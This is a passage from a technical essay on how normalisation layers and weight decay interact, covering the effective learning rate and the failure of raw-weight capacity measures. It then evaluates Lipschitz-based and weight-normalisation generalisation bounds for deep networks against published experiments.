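Let G be the length of the gradient after rescaling w to length 1. At the actual weights the gradient has length G/‖w‖, and a step has length ηG/‖w‖. What matters for the predictions is how far this step turns w, which is its length divided by ‖w‖ again:

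$$\text{angle} \approx \frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}\,G, \qquad \eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}.$$

η_eff is the effective learning rate. If the norm of the weights is ten times as large, the learning rate must be a hundred times as large to change their direction equally fast. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, make this exact by rewriting training as descent on a sphere of radius 1, which keeps only the direction of the weights and projects them back onto the sphere after each step. Their effective learning rate also includes a factor for weight decay that differs from 1 by about 0.005% at common settings.

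Without weight decay, training slows down as the weights grow. If G stays at 1, the fourth power of the length grows by about 2η² per step. Starting from length 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights reach a length of about 5.6 after 50,000 steps, and the effective learning rate falls from 0.1 to about 0.003. Van Laarhoven notes that this decline can be useful, since many training recipes lower the learning rate over time, but that it is hard to control and can depend a lot on the first steps.

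The Adam optimiser divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels one of the two factors of 1/‖w‖. Its effective learning rate is therefore η/‖w‖, which still falls as the weights grow.

### Where weight decay stops the growth

Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is its strength. The gradient is still perpendicular to the weights after this shrinking, so Pythagoras applies again:

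$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\|w_t\|^2 + \frac{\eta^2G^2}{\|w_t\|^2}.$$

The first term shrinks long weights by more, and the second lengthens short weights by more, so the length settles where the two balance. Setting the old and new lengths equal, and dropping the tiny term η²λ², gives

$$2\eta\lambda\,\|w\|^2 = \frac{\eta^2G^2}{\|w\|^2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \|w\|^4 = \frac{\eta\,G^2}{2\lambda}, \qquad \eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}}{G}.$$

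With a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0005 and G = 1, the fourth power of the length is 0.1/0.001 = 100, so the length is about 3.2, its square is 10, and the effective learning rate is 0.1/10 = 0.01.

Van Laarhoven derived this equilibrium from a simple model in which the gradients are random with mean zero. This is reasonable for late training, when the average gradient is small but gradients still vary between batches. His paper states the equilibrium rate as √(η/λ), but dividing η by the squared length gives √(ηλ), up to a constant. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) gives √(2ηλ), which agrees with the derivation here for G = 1.

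At equilibrium, the weights turn by about √(2ηλ) per step regardless of the size of the gradients, because G cancels when the effective rate multiplies the gradient. In the example this is 0.01 radians, or a little over half a degree. Li and Arora prove a version with momentum, in which the average squared step is 2ηλ/(1 + m) times the average squared length of the weights, where m is the momentum coefficient. At the usual m = 0.9, each step in the example is about 0.7% of the length of the weights.

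The table compares four settings, assuming G = 1 and treating all of a layer's weights as one vector, whose length is the layer's Frobenius norm.

| Learning rate | Weight decay | Equilibrium length | Product over 20 such layers | Effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 3.16 | 10¹⁰ | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 7.07 | 10¹⁷ | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1.78 | 10⁵ | 0.032 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 1.78 | 10⁵ | 0.0032 |

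The top two settings rotate the weights at the same rate, but their norm products differ by a factor of about ten million. The bottom two have the same norms, but one learns ten times as fast as the other. Across training runs, the raw norm mostly reflects the ratio of the learning rate to the weight decay.

Near equilibrium, the gap between the fourth power of the weights' length and its equilibrium value is multiplied by about 1 − 4ηλ at each step, so in the first setting most of the adjustment takes roughly 5,000 steps. Cutting the learning rate tenfold, as many recipes do partway through training, changes the equilibrium. The effective rate drops at once from 0.01 to 0.001, then rises slowly towards 0.0032 as the weights shrink, over something like 50,000 steps. In Li and Arora's experiments, weights could also need hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data) to settle after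 the learning rate had fallen a hundredfold.

The equilibrium is an average, and training need not come to rest there. Li and Arora show this in a toy problem where a single linear layer classifies random points by the sign of their first coordinate. Training gets close to the perfect solution with either batch normalisation or weight decay alone, but with both it repeatedly leaves any region where the error is much below √(ηλ). Close to the solution, the direction of the weights hardly changes, so the steps are too short to offset the decay and the weights shrink. Smaller weights have larger gradients, and eventually a step moves the weights out of the region. Lyu and colleagues analyse a related cycle in deep networks and argue that it steers training towards flatter regions of the loss.

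### Weight decay as a speed control

In a network without normalisation, weight decay limits the functions that training can easily reach, because smaller weights mean smaller outputs. Under normalisation, this argument applies only to the exceptions listed above, chiefly the last layer. In any scale-invariant layer, shrinking the weights can make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing the function. Van Laarhoven concluded that the penalty does not regularise these layers in the usual way. Hoffer, Banner and colleagues (2018), in *Norm matters*, also argued that weight decay acts through the effective learning rate.

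Van Laarhoven tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a network of four convolutional layers and batch normalisation, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Test error was roughly the same for combinations that have the same effective learning rate according to his theory. The best learning rate was inversely proportional to the weight decay, as expected if only their product matters. When he rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step, so that decay could no longer change their length, the amount of decay made almost no difference, except at very large values.

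Weight decay still helps normalised networks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, trained ResNet32, a residual network, on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on random batches) and no data augmentation. Weight decay raised test accuracy from 85.47% to 86.63% without batch normalisation, and from 86.13% to 90.65% with it. The gain was larger with batch normalisation, even though decay could then limit capacity only in the last layer. For VGG16, another architecture, the gains were nearly equal, at 1.7 and 1.9 points.

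To find where the gain came from, Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied weight decay to some layers and not others, this time on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with a hundred classes. Most of the improvement came from decay on the convolutional layers, while decay on the last layer, the only one without normalisation, mattered little. They also found that the effective learning rate of the first layer fell tenfold over the first 50 epochs without decay, but stayed roughly constant between the scheduled learning rate cuts with it.

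They then trained a network without weight decay, and after each epoch rescaled the weights of every normalised layer to the length they had at the same point in a run with decay. This closed almost the whole gap in test accuracy between the runs with and without decay, and adding decay to the last layer closed the rest. The rescaling itself never changed a prediction, so it could affect test accuracy only through later training steps, where the length of the weights matters only because it sets the effective learning rate. The result therefore doesn't support a capacity explanation, even though the rescaled network ended up with smaller norms as well as faster learning.

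This may also explain why Ioffe and Szegedy's classifier improved when they cut the penalty on large weights to a fifth while raising the learning rate thirtyfold. If gradients were similar and both versions reached equilibrium, the new settings would have made the weight norm about 3.5 times as large and the effective learning rate about 2.4 times as high.

The evidence that weight decay works by controlling the effective learning rate comes mostly from small image classifiers with batch normalisation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that a higher effective learning rate improves test accuracy by increasing the random noise in the training steps, and that this noise has a regularising effect.

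### Replacing weight decay with a growing learning rate

If weight decay matters only because it keeps the weight norm from growing too large for the learning rate, then raising the learning rate should work just as well as shrinking the weights. Li and Arora proved that the two are exactly equivalent at every step.

The argument without momentum is short. Write ρ = 1 − ηλ for the factor by which weight decay shrinks the weights, and suppose one run uses a fixed learning rate with decay, so that w_{t+1} = ρw_t − η∇L(w_t). Define a second set of weights that has the same direction but undoes all the shrinking so far, u_t = w_t/ρᵗ. Dividing the update by ρᵗ⁺¹, and using the fact that the gradient at u_t is ρᵗ times the gradient at w_t, gives

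$$u_{t+1} = u_t - \eta\,\rho^{-2t-1}\,\nabla L(u_t).$$

This is gradient descent with no weight decay and a learning rate that grows by a factor of 1/ρ² at every step. One factor of 1/ρ compensates for the smaller gradient and the other for the larger weight norm. The weights in the two runs point in the same direction after every step, so a fully scale-invariant network computes the same function in both runs throughout training.

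With an initial learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, the learning rate in the matching run without decay grows by 0.01% per step, or about 0.1% with momentum of 0.9. A CIFAR-10 epoch has 391 batches of 128 images, so the learning rate grows by a factor of 1.481 per epoch. Over 80 epochs it would rise from 0.1 to about 4 × 10¹², and the weights would be about 6.6 million times as long as in the run with decay. Across thirty layers, the product of the norms would be larger by a factor of more than 10²⁰⁰.

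Li and Arora tested this on CIFAR-10 with PreResNet32, a 32-layer pre-activation residual network. The weights of a layer they tracked grew exponentially, and their squared length stayed proportional to the learning rate, as the theorem predicts. The equivalence extends to the usual practice of cutting the learning rate in stages. Each stage becomes a period of slower exponential growth, with a small correction to the momentum at the start. In the experiments, the two versions followed similar curves and reached similar accuracy. They froze the last layer and also the learned scales and shifts, because otherwise the scales and shifts grew exponentially too and sometimes exceeded the largest number the 32-bit format can hold.

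### Raising the norms on purpose

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, used the equivalence to test capacity measures. They generalised the theorem so that a run with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay matches a family of runs, each with a growing learning rate and a weight decay that weakens over time. One growth rate needs no weight decay and recovers Li and Arora's schedule, while slower growth keeps some decay. Varying the growth rate can change the weight norm by any amount, but in theory the function stays the same.

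They trained a fully connected network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum. They put a normalisation layer after each hidden layer and froze the last layer, which made the network scale-invariant. They repeated the experiment at different growth rates, with and without weight decay, and recorded the test error and several capacity measures, including the path norm, the path norm divided by the margin, and a family of PAC-Bayes measures.

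The test error stayed near 10% across the whole range, while the path-norm and PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude. That is high for MNIST, and a fully connected network reached about 3% in another of their experiments. But this experiment only requires the error to stay about the same while the weights grow.

Dividing by the margin did not help, because it removes the effect of larger weights only when the outputs grow with them, as they did in the first section's example. Here the outputs stay the same as the weights grow.

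It is less obvious why the PAC-Bayes measures fail. The basic version divides the squared length of all the weights by the squared size of the noise that the network tolerates. A normalised layer with weights ten times as long should tolerate noise ten times as large, which would leave the ratio unchanged. But the measure still rose. One plausible reason is that the frozen last layer did not grow, so it could not tolerate more noise than before.

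This is strong evidence against measures computed from the raw weights of a normalised network, such as the path norm, the overall Euclidean length and the product of the layers' norms. The same function can have almost any value of these measures, so they can't explain its test error. A small raw norm doesn't show that a normalised network will generalise either, because shrinking the scale-invariant weights would make the path norm tiny even in a network that had memorised random labels.

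The argument doesn't apply to networks without normalisation, where scaling up the weights does change the outputs. It also doesn't rule out measures that rescaling doesn't change, such as the network's Lipschitz constant or a norm calculated after folding the normalisation into the weights. Such measures would be the same in both matched runs at every step, so the experiment can't provide evidence against them.

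Zhang and Louis recommend that capacity measures be explicitly unaffected by rescaling individual layers. They don't think this is enough to make a measure reliable, partly because of their ResNet-50 experiments, in which they varied the optimiser and the learning rate.

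## The case that normalisation lowers the effective norm

The matched training runs of Zhang and Louis rule out capacity measures that use the raw weights of a normalised network, but not measures that stay the same when the weights are rescaled. Than bases the strongest current defence of the norm-based explanation on one of these, the Lipschitz constant. Each normalisation layer divides its inputs by their standard deviation. Than argues that when this standard deviation is large, each layer makes the network less sensitive to its input, and the effect grows exponentially with the number of layers. The argument fails for the worst possible input, but a weaker claim about how strongly a network responds to inputs like its training data has better support.

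### Dividing by the spread

Than starts with a plain ReLU network of d layers without normalisation. Its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms, and Than proves that networks can reach this limit. Consider the class of networks in which layer k can have any spectral norm up to $s_k$. For any $a_k$ between 0 and $s_k$, some network in the class has a Lipschitz constant of exactly $a_1a_2\cdots a_d$. The proof sets each weight matrix to $a_k$ times the identity, padded with zeros where the widths differ, so that the network multiplies positive inputs by the product. With ten layers and norms of up to 2, the class contains networks with every Lipschitz constant from 0 to 1,024. Than expects those near the top to overfit and those near the bottom to underfit.

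Now put a normalisation layer $N_k$ between the weights and the activation function of every layer. Stretching factors multiply, so

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\le\; \prod_{k=1}^{d} \|W_k\|_2\;\mathrm{Lip}(N_k),$$

and the effect of normalisation depends on whether Lip($N_k$) is below 1.

Batch normalisation uses stored averages at test time. A small change in the input to channel i then changes the output by $1/\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\epsilon}$ times as much, where $\sigma_i$ is the spread of that channel over the data. Layer normalisation computes a spread σ(x) from the activations of a single example x, and near x it stretches changes by at most $1/\sqrt{\sigma(x)^2+\epsilon}$. Than's corollaries insert these factors into the product:

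$$\text{batch:}\;\; \mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\prod_{k=1}^{d}\|W_k\|_2\,\Big\|\tfrac{1}{\sigma_k}\Big\|, \qquad \text{layer:}\;\; \mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\prod_{k=1}^{d}\frac{\|W_k\|_2}{\sigma_k}.$$

In the batch version, $1/\sigma_k$ is the vector of reciprocal spreads of all the channels in layer k, and the bars denote its Euclidean length. In the layer version, $\sigma_k$ is the smallest spread that any input could produce. The spreads in both versions include the smoothing constant. If each factor were 1/10, twenty layers would lower the limit by a factor of 10²⁰.

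This extends an earlier result for a single layer. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) compared the same network with and without batch normalisation on one layer. With normalisation, the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's activations was at most γ²/σ² times its value without it, where γ is the learned scale. It was usually smaller still, because normalisation removes the part of the gradient that shifts all the activations together and the part that rescales them. Than omits γ.

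### The CIFAR-10 measurements

To measure the factors in practice, Than trained three networks on CIFAR-10: ResNet18, EfficientNet-B3 and a ten-layer ReLU network with 512 units per layer and no normalisation. Training lasted 100 epochs and used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.0001. The weight norms in most layers rose well above 1, and for ResNet18 their product reached about 10⁵⁰. The spreads also grew, and the product of 1/σ over ResNet18's 20 batch-normalisation layers was about 10⁻²⁵, a reduction Than calls "remarkably substantial".

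Multiplying the two figures gives about 10²⁵. If every layer contributed equally, each would have a weight norm of about 316 and a spread of about 18, so even with normalisation each would multiply the limit by about 18. An upper limit of 10²⁵ on the Lipschitz constant rules out almost nothing. The limit without normalisation is larger, but comparing two limits of this size doesn't show which network is more sensitive.

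A product over all the weight matrices is also the wrong formula for ResNet18, because some of the matrices lie on shortcut paths that run beside other layers, and the contributions of parallel paths add instead of multiplying.

The split between the norm product and the reduction is arbitrary. If you multiply the weights in front of a normalisation layer by ten, their norm and the spread of their outputs both grow tenfold, but the function stays the same. Doing this in all 20 normalised layers would change the norm product from 10⁵⁰ to 10⁷⁰ and the reduction from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁴⁵. Dividing each layer's weights by the spread of its outputs would instead give a norm product of 10²⁵ and no reduction. The trained network computes the same function in all three cases, so the 10⁻²⁵ cannot measure how much normalisation simplified it.

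Rescaling could also explain why Than saw the variance in some layers keep rising after the training error had nearly reached zero. Gradient steps lengthen scale-invariant weights even when the function hardly changes, and longer weights produce proportionally larger spreads. The rise therefore need not mean, as Than concluded, that normalisation penalises the network more and more strongly.

### Folding normalisation into the weights

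The way around the arbitrary split is to combine the two figures within each layer. At test time, a batch-normalised unit with weights w, stored mean μ and stored spread σ computes

$$\gamma\,\frac{w\cdot x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta \;=\; \hat w\cdot x+\hat b, \qquad \hat w=\frac{\gamma\,w}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad \hat b=\beta-\frac{\gamma\,\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}.$$

This is an ordinary unit with weights ŵ and bias b̂, so it needs no separate normalisation layer. Folding the normalisation into every unit's weights gives a matrix Ŵ for the layer, and the **effective norm** is the spectral or Frobenius norm of Ŵ. Because γ, β, μ and σ are constants at test time, *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) measures a normalisation layer jointly with the linear layer before it.

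The first layer of the small network from the first section shows why the joint measurement matters. Its weight matrix is diagonal, with entries 2 and 1. Suppose the two inputs are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, and a batch-normalisation layer with γ = 1 follows. The two units then have spreads of 2 and 1. The table omits the smoothing constant.

| Quantity | Original W₁ | W₁ × 10 | Only the first unit × 10 |
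|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm of W₁ | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Spreads of the two units | 2 and 1 | 20 and 10 | 20 and 1 |
| Largest 1/spread | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spectral norm × largest 1/spread | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Spectral norm × Than's factor | 2.24 | 2.24 | 20.02 |
| Effective norm (spectral) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three versions compute the same function and have an effective norm of 1. Measuring the weights and the normalisation separately gives the same limit for the first two, but a limit ten times higher for the third, because its largest weight and smallest spread come from different units.

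The fifth row is larger than the fourth because of an error in Than's lemma for batch normalisation. Batch normalisation scales each channel separately, so its Jacobian (the matrix of its outputs' derivatives with respect to its inputs) is diagonal, and the spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest absolute entry. Than uses the Euclidean length of the whole diagonal instead. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) gives the correct value, the largest |γ|/σ in the layer. For 512 channels with equal spreads, Than's value is √512 ≈ 23 times too large. Across the 20 normalisation layers of a standard ResNet18, which have 64 to 512 channels each, these factors multiply to more than 10²².

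Correcting the error helps Than's case. If all the channels in a layer had the same variance, the corrected lemma would give the reported reduction of 10⁻²⁵, whereas the published corollary would give only about 10⁻³. But the correct factor depends on the channel with the smallest variance, and Than reports only one variance per layer. A few channels with little variation would make the reduction much weaker than 10⁻²⁵.

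The missing scale and shift are more serious, and Than lists them as a limitation in the conclusion. Multiplying one layer's γ and β by ten in a plain chain of layers doesn't change the function, because the next normalisation layer cancels the factor. But Than's limit falls tenfold, because it includes the larger spread in that next layer and leaves out the larger γ. Repeating this at each layer would push the limit far below the true Lipschitz constant. The formula is therefore valid only when every γ is 1 or smaller, and Than doesn't report the learned values for ResNet18. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* notes that controlling the Lipschitz constant of a batch-normalised network also requires constraining γ. The folded weights already include γ.

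### A floor and no ceiling

The effective norm removes the arbitrary scale, so it allows a fair test of whether normalisation keeps a layer's norm small. For a single unit, the answer follows from the covariance matrix Σ of its inputs, which records how much they vary in each direction. The variance of w·x is wᵀΣw, and it is at most λ|w|², where λ is the variance of the inputs in the direction in which they vary most. With γ = 1 and a negligible smoothing constant, the length of the folded weights is therefore

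$$|\hat w|=\frac{|w|}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma\,w}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}}.$$

Normalisation sets a minimum on the effective norm but no maximum, because w can point in a direction in which the inputs hardly vary. Suppose one input has a spread of 1 and another a spread of 0.01. A unit that uses only the first input has an effective weight of 1, while a unit that uses only the second has an effective weight of 100, whatever the size of its raw weights. Without normalisation, a unit with a weight of 1 on the second input would pass on the faint signal unchanged, but batch normalisation enlarges it a hundredfold.

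The only general way to lower the effective norm below this minimum is through γ, which training can set to any value. Fixing every layer's Lipschitz constant by hand seems to harm training. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) reports that models tended to diverge or fail to train when rescaling gave each batch-normalisation layer a constant of exactly 1. The paper instead caps each layer's constant at an adjustable value.

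### The worst possible input

Layer normalisation can't be folded into fixed weights, because its divisor changes with each input. Than's corollary handles this by taking the smallest spread over all possible inputs. An input whose activations are all equal has a spread of zero, so the smallest value of √(σ² + ε) is √ε. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁵, each layer then contributes a factor of about 316, as RMSNorm did in the bound of Bartlett and colleagues. Twenty such layers raise the bound by a factor of about 10⁵⁰ instead of lowering it.

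The other published estimates are no better. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) gives a limit larger by a factor of the square root of the layer's width. Than's lemma shows that layer normalisation reduces changes near inputs with a large spread, but the lemma doesn't cover other inputs.

Batch normalisation has a similar problem if the layer computes its averages from the batch, as it does during training. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, treat the network as a function of a whole batch of inputs. For every depth, they construct a network with linear activation functions and orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of vectors. Every spectral norm is therefore 1, and so is their product, but the Lipschitz constant grows exponentially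 with depth even though the activations keep a fixed overall size.

The proof compares two almost identical batches. In the first, the examples leave at least one direction unused. In the second, they extend very slightly into that direction. Successive normalisation layers enlarge this slight extension until it is about as large as the variation in the other directions. The first batch has nothing in the unused direction to enlarge, so the two outputs end up far apart. This is the effect, over many layers, of the missing upper bound described in the previous subsection.

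The result is consistent with Than's theorem, whose limit also becomes large when the spreads are small. Than's condition that the spreads be large doesn't exclude such networks, because multiplying all the orthogonal weights by a thousand would make the spreads a thousand times larger without changing the function or its exponential sensitivity.

Soleymani and colleagues also tested the mechanism on trained networks by adding noise to images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used either ordinary pixel noise, which adds directions the image lacked, or noise confined to the directions already present. At the same noise level, pixel noise lowered accuracy, confidence and margins much more. In one case, barely visible pixel noise made the network misclassify a handwritten 5, while much stronger noise in the existing directions did not, even though it made the digit look more like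 an 8. They conclude that assuming a small Lipschitz constant may be unrealistic when studying how normalised networks generalise.

Earlier work on random weights also found that normalisation can increase sensitivity. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Schoenholz, 2019) analysed wide batch-normalised networks before training. Without skip connections (shortcuts around layers), batch normalisation itself makes gradients grow exponentially with depth, and neither the size of the initial weights nor the choice of activation function can prevent it. The paper also observed that a single training step brought the gradients into a much narrower range. *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (Meterez and Immer, 2023) showed that some weights avoid this growth, by constructing batch-normalised networks with linear activations whose gradients stay bounded at any depth, provided the inputs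 in a batch are linearly independent.

Normalisation alone therefore doesn't determine how sensitive a network is. Sensitivity also depends on the weights, so any account of generalisation must explain why training would lead to weights that make the network less sensitive.

### A bound with the norms inside a logarithm

A huge Lipschitz constant does less damage if only its logarithm enters the bound. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks*, proved a bound of this kind as part of a study of when adding layers lowers test loss. It covers residual networks that normalise after each addition, so layer l turns its input z into $N_l(z+h_l(z))$, where $h_l$ is the layer's own computation. For losses between 0 and 1, a network with p weights and n training examples satisfies, up to smaller terms,

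$$\text{test loss}\;\le\;\text{training loss}+2\sqrt{\frac{2p\,\ln\!\big(2\,b\,L\,\Lambda\sqrt{n}+1\big)}{n}}.$$

Here L is the number of layers, b the largest Frobenius norm allowed in any layer, and Λ the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in one layer's weights. The formula assumes that the loss changes no faster than the network's output.

The proof covers the set of possible weights with a fine grid. A larger Λ requires a finer grid, but only the logarithm of the number of grid points matters, and this is roughly p times the logarithm of the fineness. Normalisation makes Λ smaller by limiting the length of the activations that reach each layer, but it also multiplies Λ by the worst-case stretch of every later normalisation layer. Cheng and colleagues bound that stretch by 2γ/√ε for layer normalisation and RMSNorm, where γ is the largest learned scale. For batch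 normalisation, they consider only the fixed test-time version.

A constant of 10²⁵ adds only about 58 to the logarithm. The bound is now large mainly because of the number of weights. In a 20-layer network with γ = 1, ε = 0.00001 and layers $h_l$ that don't stretch their inputs, each normalised layer multiplies Λ by about 1,265, so the logarithm is roughly 150. With 50,000 examples and 1.65 million weights, the size of the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels, the bound is about 200. Bringing it below 1 would take around 1,200 examples per weight.

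The bound is also almost the same for a network trained on true labels as for one trained on random labels, because any difference in their norms barely changes the logarithm. But it does show that, with enough data, a guarantee about normalised networks can be valid without controlling the Lipschitz constant.

### Sensitivity near the data

Than's argument survives only as a claim about the inputs a network actually receives. Batch normalisation fixes the spread of a unit's outputs over the training data at about |γ|, whatever the unit's weights, so the outputs for two random training images typically differ by about 1.4|γ|. This limits the unit's response to variation in the data but not to other changes, which fits the noise experiments above. Test images come from the same source as the training images, so variation in the data is the kind that matters for generalisation.

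Than's most general theorem applies to this case, because it needs only local Lipschitz constants. Divide the space of possible inputs into N cells, of which T contain at least one training example. Let $n_i$ be the number of training examples in cell i, $L_i$ the largest slope of the loss within that cell, and $\lambda_i$ the average distance between a training example in the cell and a new input that falls into the same cell. If the loss is never larger than C, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

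$$\text{test loss}\le\text{training loss}+\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\lambda_iL_i+C(\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2N/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2C\,T\ln(2N/\delta)}{n}.$$

A new input usually falls into a cell that already contains training examples. If the loss changes slowly within that cell, its value at the new input is close to its value at those examples. The last two terms cover the risk that the training set represents the cells in the wrong proportions. Cells without training examples don't enter the sum. The loss may jump at some inputs, as long as new inputs land on them with probability zero.

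Smaller cells reduce the distances, but having too many cells makes the bound useless. With 50,000 examples, C = 1, δ = 1% and every cell occupied, the last two terms add up to about 0.10 for 10 cells, 0.38 for 100 and 1.68 for 1,000. A useful bound therefore needs cells that hold more than a hundred examples on average. Than scales the images so that their length is at most 1. If the average distance within a cell were 0.5, then with 100 cells the average slope of the loss would have to be below about 1.2 for the bound to be useful.

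Than doesn't measure these slopes. The corollary for normalised networks replaces every $L_i$ with the global limit from the product formula, which brings back the 10²⁵ for ResNet18 and loses the advantage of the local theorem. The local theorem applies to any network, so it favours normalisation only if normalised networks have smaller slopes near the data.

There is some evidence that they do. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, proved a bound that uses two quantities measured on the training data. H is the greatest length of any training input or of its activations in any hidden layer, and J is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian between any two layers. For a network of d layers with smooth activation functions that classifies every training example correctly, their simplified version is

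$$\text{test error}\le\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\left(\frac{J}{\text{margin}}+d^3J^2\right)H\,A+d^2J\,B}{\sqrt n}+d\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where the margin is the smallest on the training set, and J and H are at least 1. A and B contain the weight norms, and both combine the layers by adding. A uses the same sum of row lengths as the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, and B uses the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. The product of spectral norms is gone. If J and H stay moderate, the bound grows as a power of the depth instead of exponentially.

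The lower bounds described earlier don't rule this out, because they apply to classes defined only by weight norms. But uniform convergence requires a class chosen before seeing the data, and J and H depend on the data. Wei and Ma solve this by changing the loss. They multiply the network's success on an example by factors that equal 1 while the activations and Jacobians stay within set limits and fall to 0 at twice those limits, so the new loss rises to its maximum of 1 wherever the network is too sensitive. The new loss is never smaller than the original, and the two are equal on the training data if the limits are set to the values found there. The change also removes the steep regions far from the data, so the new loss has a moderate Lipschitz constant everywhere and an ordinary covering argument works. The proof limits the Jacobians between all pairs of layers, because if it limited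 only the slope of the output, that slope could still change abruptly.

The theorem isn't stated for normalised networks, but a batch-normalised network with its stored averages folded in is an ordinary network with added constants. It is then natural to use the folded weights in A and B, and J and H don't depend on the arbitrary scale of the raw weights. The values are still too large to be useful for deep networks, since d³/√n is already about 36 for 20 layers and 50,000 examples.

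However, Wei and Ma measured a quantity suggested by the bound. They trained a 16-layer wide residual network (WideResNet) on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation. For each training image, they multiplied the length of the activations after each of the network's three blocks by the slope of the output with respect to those activations, added the three products and divided the sum by the margin. The 100 largest values were far higher in the network without batch normalisation. This is direct evidence that batch normalisation lowers sensitivity near the data, though it comes from one architecture and only the most extreme training images.

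They also penalised the slope of the margin with respect to the activations after normalisation layers and residual blocks. They reasoned that since normalisation already limits the length of the activations, the penalty should limit the product that appears in the bound. Test error on CIFAR-10 was lower with the penalty in every setting they compared.

| Setting | Test error without penalty | Test error with penalty |
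|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, low learning rate | 5.98% | 5.46% |
| Batch normalisation, no data augmentation | 10.44% | 8.25% |
| Layer normalisation | 6.20% | 5.57% |

The gains in the first two rows suggest that reducing local sensitivity further can help even with batch normalisation. At standard settings and without the penalty, the network reached 4.43% with batch normalisation and 6.65% without normalisation. The penalty closed only about a third of the gap between layer and batch normalisation.

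## Weight normalisation, where the norm is fixed by design

Weight normalisation divides each unit's weights by their length, so the unit's effective norm doesn't depend on the data. Batch normalisation divides by the spread of the unit's outputs instead, which can be close to zero, so it puts no upper limit on the effective norm. For some versions of weight normalisation, theorists have proved norm-based generalisation bounds that don't grow exponentially with depth. If normalised networks generalise well because their norms are small, the effect should be easiest to see with weight normalisation.

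### Length and direction as separate parameters

Salimans and Kingma (2016), in *Weight Normalization*, proposed writing each unit's weight vector w as

$$w = g\,\frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

where v is a vector with as many entries as w, and g is a single number. Gradient descent trains g and v instead of w. Dividing by ‖v‖ cancels the length of v, so w has length |g|. In the small network of the first section, the first hidden unit has weights (2, 0). These correspond to g = 2 and v = (1, 0), or equally to g = 2 and v = (5, 0).

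The gradient splits in the same way:

$$\nabla_g L = \nabla_w L\cdot\frac{v}{\|v\|}, \qquad \nabla_v L = \frac{g}{\|v\|}\left(\nabla_w L - \nabla_g L\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}\right).$$

The scale g receives the part of the gradient that points along the weights, and v receives the part perpendicular to them. The vector v is therefore scale-invariant, so each gradient step lengthens it and lowers its effective learning rate, as happens to the weights in front of a normalisation layer. Salimans and Kingma argue that this makes the method tolerate a wide range of learning rates.

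The scale g affects the function, unlike the length of v, and nothing in the method limits it. A weight-normalised network can compute every function that the same network with ordinary weights can. Salimans and Kingma wanted faster training, not smaller norms, and chose their starting values accordingly. For each unit, they measure the spread of v·x/‖v‖ on one batch and set g to the reciprocal of that spread. In the previous section's example, a unit that reads only the input with a spread of 0.01 would start with g = 100, the same effective weight that batch normalisation would give it.

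Fixing g at 1 would not make the layer norms small either. A layer of 100 units would have 100 rows of length 1, so its Frobenius norm would be 10, the same as for the identity matrices that made the Frobenius bounds so large in the second section. A useful bound therefore needs either a different norm or a smaller fixed scale.

### Limiting the sum of the weights

Xu and Wang (2018), in *Understanding Weight Normalized Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, chose a different norm from a family called $L_{p,q}$. Each unit's value is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights, each raised to the power p. The layer's norm combines the values of all its units in the same way, using q instead of p. With p = q = 2 this is the Frobenius norm. With p = 2 and q infinite, it is the largest of the units' values, so giving every unit the same g fixes the $L_{2,\infty}$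 norm.

The bound doesn't depend on width if 1/p + 1/q is at least 1. The Frobenius norm meets this condition, but $L_{2,\infty}$, which corresponds to the form of weight normalisation that people use, does not. For that norm, the bound grows by a factor of the square root of the width with each hidden layer, and a lower bound shows that some growth with width is unavoidable.

The cleanest case is $L_{1,\infty}$, where the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights, including its bias, add up to a fixed constant c. For c = 1, k hidden layers, m inputs between −1 and 1, and an output layer of norm at most $c_o$, the Rademacher complexity satisfies

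$$R \le \frac{2\,c_o\sqrt{k+2+\ln(m+1)}}{\sqrt n}.$$

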